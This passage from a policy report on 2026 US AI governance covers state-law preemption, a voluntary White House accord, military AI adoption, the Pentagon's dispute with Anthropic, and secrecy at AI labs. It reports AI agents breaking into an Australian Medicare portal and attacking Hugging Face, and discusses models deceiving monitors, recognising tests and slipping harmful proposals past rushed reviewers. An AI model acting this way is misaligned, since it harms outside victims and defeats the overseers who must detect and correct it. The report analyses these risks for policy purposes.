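Bullock nevertheless thinks the draft would do harm as written, because it would override too much. For three years, it would bar any state law "specifically regulating" the development of a model. No earlier preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody can predict how courts would read it. Bullock would call the exchange very reasonable if the draft overrode only the three frontier laws, but Trahan's own list suggests that it reaches further. The list includes AB 2013 and part of another California law, which requires AI companies to mark images and video as AI-made. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the draft could also override a law on chatbots if that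 law required changes in how companies train them.

### Which versions replace the duties

| Proposal | What it would take from the states | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Most AI-specific rules, for ten and later five years | Nothing comparable |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Nothing directly, but it threatens lawsuits and lost funding | No safety duties |
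| White House framework of March 2026 | Rules on AI development | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| June 2026 draft | Rules on AI development, for three years | Published frameworks, incident reports and licensed audits |
| Senate plan of September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty to design against catastrophic risks and a federal power to block releases |

Only the last two would replace the duties, and each leaves something out. The state laws define critical safety incidents to include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but the June draft drops that case. The draft is broader in another way, because it doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify on other grounds. But deception against the developer is the clearest early sign of misalignment named in any of these laws, and under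 the draft a developer could legally keep it secret.

The draft also protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law, so an engineer who saw a model evade its monitors would probably not be covered. CAISI could punish a company for refusing an audit, but the draft doesn't clearly give it the power to make a company correct precautions that an auditor finds inadequate. Trahan's office has told critics it may fix both problems.

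The Senate plan appears stronger, although its text hasn't been published. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge a block in federal court and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats. Those threats come mainly from people misusing AI that works as intended, so a duty of care built around them could leave out AI that behaves in ways its developers didn't intend.

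### The White House Accord

While the Senate talks stalled, the White House turned to the companies themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of oversight that frontier developers should have:

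1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

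The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Sacks defended it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed but called it only "a start" and wants Congress to go further. They disagree about what happens next, but neither objects to the four layers.

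The layers are well chosen for a future in which AI is misaligned. The first explicitly mentions alignment and unintended hacking, unlike the June draft's definition of an incident. The fourth could help bad news get through even when executives don't want to hear it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. But the fourth layer offers little protection on its own, since OpenAI already had a board committee for safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

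The larger weakness is that companies can apparently keep their audits private, so outsiders won't learn whether they are keeping the promise. In the race models, a developer slows down only if it can trust its rivals to do the same, and six unverified promises give each signatory little reason to trust the others. In early August, the government had set up a separate voluntary scheme to review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the scheme's rules were not public either.

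The accord also did not extend these promises abroad. When he announced it, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026).

### The measure in both futures

In a future of rivalry, removing the state laws would gain about a week, and could lose time if weaker security duties make it easier to steal a model. The gain could grow if many states passed costly rules, which is a reason for Congress to write one good rule before that happens.

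In a future with misaligned AI, loosening the rules would mean losing the duty to report a deceptive model, the audits due in Illinois from 2028, and the published frameworks that let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. These measures have limits. California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it didn't stop them. OpenAI chose to let METR investigate, as no state yet required an audit. But the laws do provide a way for warnings to reach people who don't profit from ignoring them, even if the next company is less forthcoming.

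At the invented exchange rate used earlier for export controls, a month of safety work lowers the chance of losing control by 1 percentage point. The six days saved by removing the duties would then lower it by a fifth of a point, and only if developers spent all six on safety. Removing the duties is a mistake at that rate if they lower the chance by more than a fifth of a point. To favor removing them anyway, someone would have to believe either that the reports and audits are almost worthless or that the rules cost far more than 2%.

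Congress could also preempt the state laws by replacing their duties with federal ones. A federal law with licensed auditors and a deception clause would do better than the state laws in a misalignment future, and it would remove the threat of fifty different sets of state rules in a rivalry future. CAISI would need months to write its rules and license the first auditors, so a law that overrode the state laws as soon as it was signed would leave developers without an outside check in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

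## Rapid military adoption of AI

Rapid military adoption is the clearest example of a security measure that puts AI in roles where its failures do more harm. Supporters can present it as sensible in any future, because a military that uses AI well is stronger against every opponent. Adoption includes both drafting supply orders, where that argument is reasonable, and choosing targets, where it is much weaker.

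### What the American military uses AI for

Most published figures concern office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It had reached 1.5 million daily users by mid-June 2026 (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In one week in September, more than 2 million people used it, out of more than 3 million eligible soldiers, civilian employees and contractors (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

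The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal started with Google's Gemini. On August 31 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and it has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the portal's use for document-heavy work in planning, logistics and administration, including travel forms. One official complained in September that he couldn't build agents on the platform or connect it to his inbox. He said that with Claude at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

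Militaries also use AI much closer to combat. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier model on classified networks. Its classified uses include Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines battlefield data and helps commanders find targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that people made the final decisions there. Before Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* also lists weapons, combat simulators and coordination between the services as military uses of AI.

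### The January 2026 strategy

The pace comes from a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define "alignment", which officials may also use to mean agreement among offices.

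Several of his orders turn this judgment into routine:

- The department should be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
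- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth also started seven projects, including GenAI.mil, and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. Another of the projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. The statement about imperfect alignment therefore applies to AI used in attacks as well as AI used to fill out travel forms.

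Thirty days is little time to find a model's flaws. If the public found half of a model's remaining serious flaws every 30 days, a model that entered military service after 30 days would still have half of them undiscovered, compared with an eighth after 90 days. The government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret clearance, but that vetting covered the company, and each new model can behave differently.

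Hegseth has ordered that systems be built from replaceable parts, so that the department can change one supplier's component without rebuilding the rest. He wants this for speed, but it would also help against misalignment by making it easier to remove a model that nobody trusts.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The company gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for surveillance by AI.

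At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to let a supplier have a veto. He threatened either to label Anthropic a threat to the supply chain or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without limits. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

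Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

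Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that a lawful process would have weighed the risks of the two uses that Anthropic refused. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably take the case.

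The Pentagon has a fair point that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because an elected government is accountable for its wars in a way that a company isn't. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also denies wanting weapons that operate without human involvement, so the two sides' disagreement about weapons may have been mainly over who sets the limit.

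But the fear of a sudden shutdown doesn't fit Anthropic's terms. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see how the military used the model or interfere with it. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as a commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Removing a supplier's contract terms doesn't prevent such refusals or stop a model from pursuing goals of its own.

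Anthropic's two limits are also a poor guide to where misalignment would do the most harm. Mass surveillance, which the company ruled out, is dangerous mainly when AI works as its operators intend. Offensive cyber operations, which it allowed, can give an agent tools and access that would be very dangerous if the agent were misaligned.

### The case for speed

In a future of rivalry, if an armed force gathers information and makes decisions faster than its opponent, it can act before the opponent understands the situation. A reputation for doing this may also deter an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejects calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

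The strongest argument for rapid adoption comes from cyber defense. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, also from the America First Policy Institute, points out that AI systems can find thousands of flaws in software that people thought was secure. He estimates that models anyone can download catch up with the frontier in three months on average. If defenders take a year to adopt a new model, attackers will have had a comparable one for about nine months.

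Officers also learn what AI can do by using it. One official won't look at his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Learning by use is a sensible way to find common mistakes in documents, but a bad way to find rare failures in weapons, because the first failure may be disastrous.

The decision-making advantage from AI shrinks if the opponent automates too. If both sides cut decision time from an hour to ten minutes, neither gains on the other, and both have 50 fewer minutes to notice a false report. Mahmood warns that the potential for large-scale malfunction grows as AI agents enter higher-stakes settings, but he still wants faster adoption across the government.

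### If the models are misaligned

The argument that a military can lose control of its own technology predates today's AI systems. Richard Danzig, Navy secretary under President Clinton, made it in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argued that it is not the same as security. He expected complex, opaque and interacting systems to cause accidents and unforeseen effects, and to invite sabotage. Deterrence can't prevent accidents, and rivals would copy the technology and might handle it less carefully. He wanted the United States to plan for such failures with its allies and even its opponents.

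The 2026 incidents, in which large numbers of agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, support his warning about unforeseen effects. But they happened in tests by companies and a government institute, and no armed force is known to have suffered a disaster caused by a misaligned model. That is weak reassurance, since militaries have reasons to hide failures. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept had to sue even for contract records.

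Danzig also expected little from keeping "humans in the loop", meaning that a person approves what the machine proposes. The value of approval depends on how much time the person has. An officer who reviews 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If AI proposes 480, the officer has one minute for each and will probably check only whether it looks normal. A misaligned system could then get its proposals approved just by making them look normal.

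Useful systems also tend to gain permissions. A chatbot can draft a letter without access to other systems, but an assistant that answers mail needs the inbox, and an agent that orders spare parts needs accounts and the power to spend money. The official who missed these features was right that they would save him hours. The Pentagon was already training sailors to build agents in July. A model that turns out to be misaligned would have all of its permissions at once, even if each one seems minor on its own.

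Tests designed for ordinary software are less reliable for AI systems that can recognize when they are being tested. If a targeting program makes no serious error in 3,000 trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided that the trials resemble real use. They can't be as confident about a goal-directed system that recognizes the trials, because it may behave differently in real use. Military exercises may be easy to recognize because they have invented countries and tidy scripts. Testing still catches ordinary errors, but another 30,000 trials of the same kind would reveal little about how such a system would behave in a war.

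Commanders may also be unable to stop using a system they no longer trust. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best evidence so far. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude immediately but allowed a six-month phase-out. On September 10, more than six months later, Michael estimated that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched months earlier. During an armed conflict, the government had therefore kept using a product it officially considered a security risk. Anthropic had offered to help with the change, but a misaligned model might not cooperate, and it might have to be removed within hours.

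Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several. This protects it if a supplier drops out or falls behind, but protects it less well against misalignment, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and the models may share flaws. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems with clever inputs, so an enemy might find a trick that works on all of them. Mahmood thinks adversaries can probably also plant hidden behaviors in American models.

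### Models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues put copies of one language model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some runs turned into arms races, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

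In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

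These results are a strong reason not to let such models manage a crisis, but they are weaker evidence that the models are misaligned. A model that escalates in a game may be following the researchers' instructions to play a leader in a confrontation. The models may also have detected that the crisis was simulated and that nobody would die. Armed forces also use AI mostly to advise people, whereas these models made decisions alone.

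*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, added a human comparison by having 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made many of the same broad choices but differed on individual actions. The differences depended on which model the researchers used, what instructions they gave it and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. A model whose advice about violence changes with the wording of a question is a liability even if it has no hidden goals. The models in all three studies are older than those the military now receives, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

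### Grading the uses

Planners could score military uses separately, according to what a misaligned system could reach and whether anyone could stop it.

| Use | What a misaligned system could do | What would limit the harm | Case for fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work with no access to other systems | Leak or slant documents in many offices | Readers notice errors, and the old methods still work | Close to no-regret |
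| Intelligence summaries and planning | Give commanders a false picture | Staff who read the original reports | Good, if independent checks remain |
| Cyber defense | Weaken defenses from inside | Narrow permissions and logs the agent can't edit | Strong, because attackers are also fast |
| Cyber attack | Spread beyond the intended target | Human approval for each new network | Weak without strict containment |
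| Target selection with human approval | Cause unlawful killings or escalation | Enough time for each review | No faster than reviewers can work |
| Autonomous weapons | Attack without orders | Limits on area, time and ammunition | Depends on the weapon |
| Nuclear warning and command | Contribute to a nuclear war | Independent sensors and human decisions | None that justifies the risk |

A system's lethality can be a misleading guide to the risk of losing control of it. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship can kill without human approval, but it covers a small area, carries limited ammunition and runs software too narrow to plan anything. A general-purpose agent that maintains a fleet's networks carries no weapons, yet it could disable every ship. Each move down the table, toward greater danger, needs its own approval because it can happen without a new purchase,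 for example when someone connects an office assistant to a classified network.

Planners who treat military adoption of AI as a single measure can miss large differences in risk between systems. Suppose, with hypothetical scores, that adopting office assistants quickly and adopting targeting systems quickly would each gain 5 points in a future of rivalry. In a future with misaligned AI, adopting the assistants quickly would lose 1 point, while adopting the targeting systems quickly would lose 50.

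| What the government hurries | Gain in rivalry future | Loss in misalignment future | Worth hurrying if the misalignment future is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Targeting systems | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Both as one package | 10 | 51 | 16% |

A planner who puts the chance of a future with misaligned AI at 20% would reject a package that includes both AI assistants and targeting systems, and so lose the useful assistants. A planner who puts it at 12% would accept the package and get targeting systems that aren't worth their risk. Planners can avoid both mistakes only by deciding on each use separately.

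### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have already treated nuclear weapons as a special case in the military use of AI. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Trump and Xi's agreement of November 2026, as Treasury Secretary Bessent described it, is broader but vaguer, covering military decisions in general.

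Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a line. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, known as the "dead hand", as a precedent, although it never ran without people. They accept that AI might make some launch decisions more rational. But its abilities develop unevenly, and a system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively.

A pledge that covers only the final decision also leaves out much of what shapes it. A president with minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, who sees only an AI system's summary of the radar data, formally controls the decision but may be unable to tell that the summary is wrong. The 2022 wording is better because it includes the actions that inform the decision. No outside inspector checks whether governments keep any of these promises, but each government can protect itself without an agreement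 by making sure that at least one set of sensor readings reaches its commanders without passing through an AI model.

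## Secrecy and government control around AI laboratories

Military AI gives an advantage only while rivals can't steal it, so governments that adopt AI quickly also want to secure the laboratories that build it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. Securing the laboratories can mean keeping four different things secret, and secrecy has different effects on each.

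| Secret | Effect of secrecy in a rivalry future | Effect of secrecy in a misalignment future |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protects the leader's lead | Keeps copies where the developer can still correct them |
| Algorithmic methods, the know-how for building better models | Protects the lead, but slows the leader's own staff | Slows careless imitators, but also withholds methods that make models safer |
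| What the models can do | Delays a rival's reaction by some months, but leaves allies and defenders unprepared | Shields the developer from criticism and deprives everyone else of warning |
| What has gone wrong | Helps until someone fixes the flaw | Leaves victims and other developers exposed to the same failure |

### Model weights

A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model can run it immediately without paying to train it. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models and models that anyone can download trail the best American ones by about eight months. It also expects foreign governments to make a special effort to steal any model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use it to build their own successors. Weight security becomes more valuable as the American lead grows, because a single theft could erase all of it. In the Institute's best case,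 tighter chip controls and limits on distillation would extend the lead to more than two years.

A developer that discovers its AI model is dangerously misaligned can retrain or shut down the copies on its own computers. It can't do this to a copy on another country's servers, whose owners may have removed the safeguards and may not know about the flaw. Nor can it correct a copy that the model has made of itself outside the developer's control. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker doubts that any system can contain a superintelligence indefinitely but thinks strong containment can give people time to find better solutions.

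Defenses against spies and defenses against a misaligned model overlap only partly, because the model is already inside and may have permission to use many of the developer's systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that could help with both. The design divides a facility into strictly separate parts and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The Institute for Progress suggests testing future models in a similarly secure facility, which would make a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face less likely.

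In 2024 RAND defined the five levels of security for AI model weights that most later work uses. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most opportunistic professionals, level 3 crime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress found that the companies still could not stop a well-resourced state from taking their weights.

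Developers have more security guidance than they did. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines existing standards for gaps, considering threats from both foreign states and insiders. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for security level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In August, the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which private companies may use voluntarily. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft is meant to prepare for more specific guidelines. None of these documents requires a company to reach a particular security level.

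The expense hardly justifies the delay. The Institute for Progress cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large, highly secure data center for running finished models. That is less than a tenth of a percent of what the biggest technology companies invested in 2025, although securing the much larger sites that train models would cost more. Inconvenience is a greater burden than the expense, but a legal requirement that applied to every company would keep it from putting careful ones at a disadvantage.

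Weight security can also hinder safety research, because some researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. Developers can let them work inside the secure facility, which is slower but preserves most of the benefit. If they do, weight security is close to a no-regret measure. The main remaining risk, which chip controls share, is that a developer may use its more secure lead to develop AI faster.

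### Algorithmic methods

Protecting methods is much harder, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, lists 44 ways for an attacker to get these methods. The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk, since a major discovery may be simple enough to explain at a party.

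Methods are worth stealing because they substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a rival eight months behind in methods stole all of them, it would be like doubling its chips, and a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to fivefold. The thief would still need enough chips, data and engineers to use the methods. But unlike a stolen model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterward.

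Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's five security levels to the protection of methods. The main defense at the higher levels is compartmentalization, which divides secrets among groups so that few people know more than one part. Level 3 noticeably constrains daily work. Level 4 adds strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships and reviews of what staff publish. At level 5, researchers would work only at approved sites, possibly live there, and belong to no more than one of the most sensitive groups. The experts mostly agreed that such measures work and are expensive, but not on whether they are worth it.

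Compartments can make a misaligned model harder to detect, because its flaws may show in several places at once. A researcher who sees a model behave oddly needs to ask whether other teams have seen the same thing, but under strict compartments, asking would be a security violation. RAND's level 4 also includes planting false information to trace leaks, which could mislead a safety reviewer who doesn't know about it. Security need not silence staff entirely, since level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers and each higher level keeps the measures of the levels below.

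Some methods also make models safer. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained this method before its publication could have made all of its models more useful and better aligned. That would have been a loss for the leader in a rivalry future, but partly a gain in a misalignment future, because a rival's misaligned model endangers everyone. Many methods will both improve control and add capability, so planners have to judge them one by one. RAND takes no position on which to share.

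### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The security case for keeping failures secret is weaker, because an incident report rarely helps a rival build anything. The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows the harm a delayed report can do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

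OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

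| Period in 2026 | Who knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Possibly nobody | up to 54 days |
| August 12 to September 10 | OpenAI | at least 29 days |
| September 10 to September 19 | OpenAI and Services Australia, but not the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It reported the breach four weeks later in an email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

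The direct harm seems to have been small, but the missed warning could have been valuable. The agent broke into the portal weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If anyone had noticed in June, the company would have known that its unprotected agents would break into outside systems, and it could have tightened its test environments.

Poor monitoring accounts for the first 54 days of the delay, and secrecy for the 29 after that. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, had it applied, might have cut those 29 days to three, but it could not have shortened the first 54. New York's rule also requires a report to the state, which does little to help a victim in Canberra. Reporting duties need to come with a duty to monitor internal agents, and victims should be among the first to hear.

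Some secrecy was justified, because a public announcement before Services Australia fixed the vulnerability in its server would have helped hackers. That is a reason to tell the victim privately on the first day and the public after the repair. By then, a rival learns little of military value from the disclosure, while other developers learn what to look for in their own agents. If the agent had belonged to a classified government project, OpenAI might have needed official permission to tell Australia at all. Limits on sharing information between teams could also have prevented the search across billions of runs that uncovered the breach.

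### Kokotajlo's argument against building AGI in secret

Secrecy about capabilities matters most if a laboratory is close to AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns of the danger in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that developers already announce new capabilities three to nine months after they first have them. If AI research is running at nearly twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month delay now hides about as much progress as an eleven-month delay did before.

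His argument proceeds as follows:

1. A project that reaches AGI will try to hide it for longer, since its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. Meanwhile they will use the system to build stronger ones.
2. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
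3. These decision-makers will be in a hurry and will have reasons to believe that their methods work. Some alignment failures lead a system to hide the failure itself, and in a very capable system even one of those could be catastrophic.
4. The most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned but that the small group believes is aligned.
5. If the group is lucky and the AI is aligned, a few people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

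Telling the president would not solve the problem. Kokotajlo expects project leaders to bring the White House in early and ask for help with security against China. Employees who later raise concerns will look like traitors, and officials will hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them could leak.

The second step is the most important, and it doesn't depend on bad motives. A few dozen people can easily miss something that thousands would find. Kokotajlo proposes that developers give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, and he expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to alignment. If the secret project has 50 people working on alignment, each of the 10,000 outsiders would have to contribute about 5% as much as an insider to increase the total effort tenfold, which seems possible but not certain. Even at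 1%, they would triple it.

The fourth step is a prediction, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in it. It depends on alignment being hard. If alignment turns out to be easy, a small group could get it right in secret, and the concentration of power would be the main remaining objection.

He wants developers to publish the scores of their best internal models once they pass a set threshold. He also wants them to publish a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and let employees criticize it publicly without prior approval. He does not want them to release the weights.

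### Whether publishing results feeds the race

Kokotajlo once believed the usual argument for secrecy, that rivals speed up when they learn how far ahead a developer is. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can in any case, and that China will find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The reply is right only if a rival learns something from publication that it would not otherwise have known, and has room to go faster. On the first condition, Kokotajlo's case is good for China but weaker for other American companies, which have no state intelligence service and are the competitors most likely to overtake a developer that slows down. On the second, he disagrees with Rendall and colleagues. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't yet racing toward superintelligence, a dramatic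 announcement could prompt it to start. Either way, a publication rule lets a rival learn of advances earlier by the length of the secrecy gap, which is currently months.

The race models are inconclusive about secrecy. In Armstrong's model, knowing each other's capabilities makes a race between two very hostile teams more dangerous but hardly changes one among five. These models leave out the public. Kokotajlo's project leaders want secrecy partly because they fear that someone would stop them. If that fear is realistic, publication could slow the race as well as speed it up.

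When a developer publishes a score, competitors learn that something is possible, which can point them in a promising direction, but they don't learn how to do it. Publishing a safety case might reveal more. Governments can give the public the conclusions and reserve dangerous details for evaluators who have security clearances and no stake in the project, whether they visit the laboratory or work inside it.

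| Subject | For the public | For cleared evaluators only |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores of the strongest model in internal use | Transcripts of tests on hacking and biological weapons |
| Safety case | The argument and its main evidence | Training details needed to check it |
| Incidents | What happened, when and why, after the repair | Full logs and flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Security | The level a company has reached | The layout of its defenses |
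| Government reviews | The rules, thresholds and reviewers | The test questions, since developers could train models on them |

The weights would stay with the developer. Evaluators could run the model on the developer's systems instead of taking a copy.

The US government currently keeps secret even the information in the public column of the table's last row. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies could get early access to the models best at hacking, but they can't block a launch (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026). The rules for these reviews were ready by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is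 done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House won't disclose what is in the rules, who has seen them or when companies will use them.

Confidential access for evaluators is sensible, but keeping the rules secret has no comparable benefit. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers look for models that evade human control or only for models that help hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs based only on trust in institutions and proposes ways to strengthen the order.

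Cleared evaluators are also a poor substitute for public scrutiny if the government can silence them by withdrawing their clearances. They would need a legal right to take their concerns to Congress and to publish a summary that omits dangerous details.

### One project run by the state

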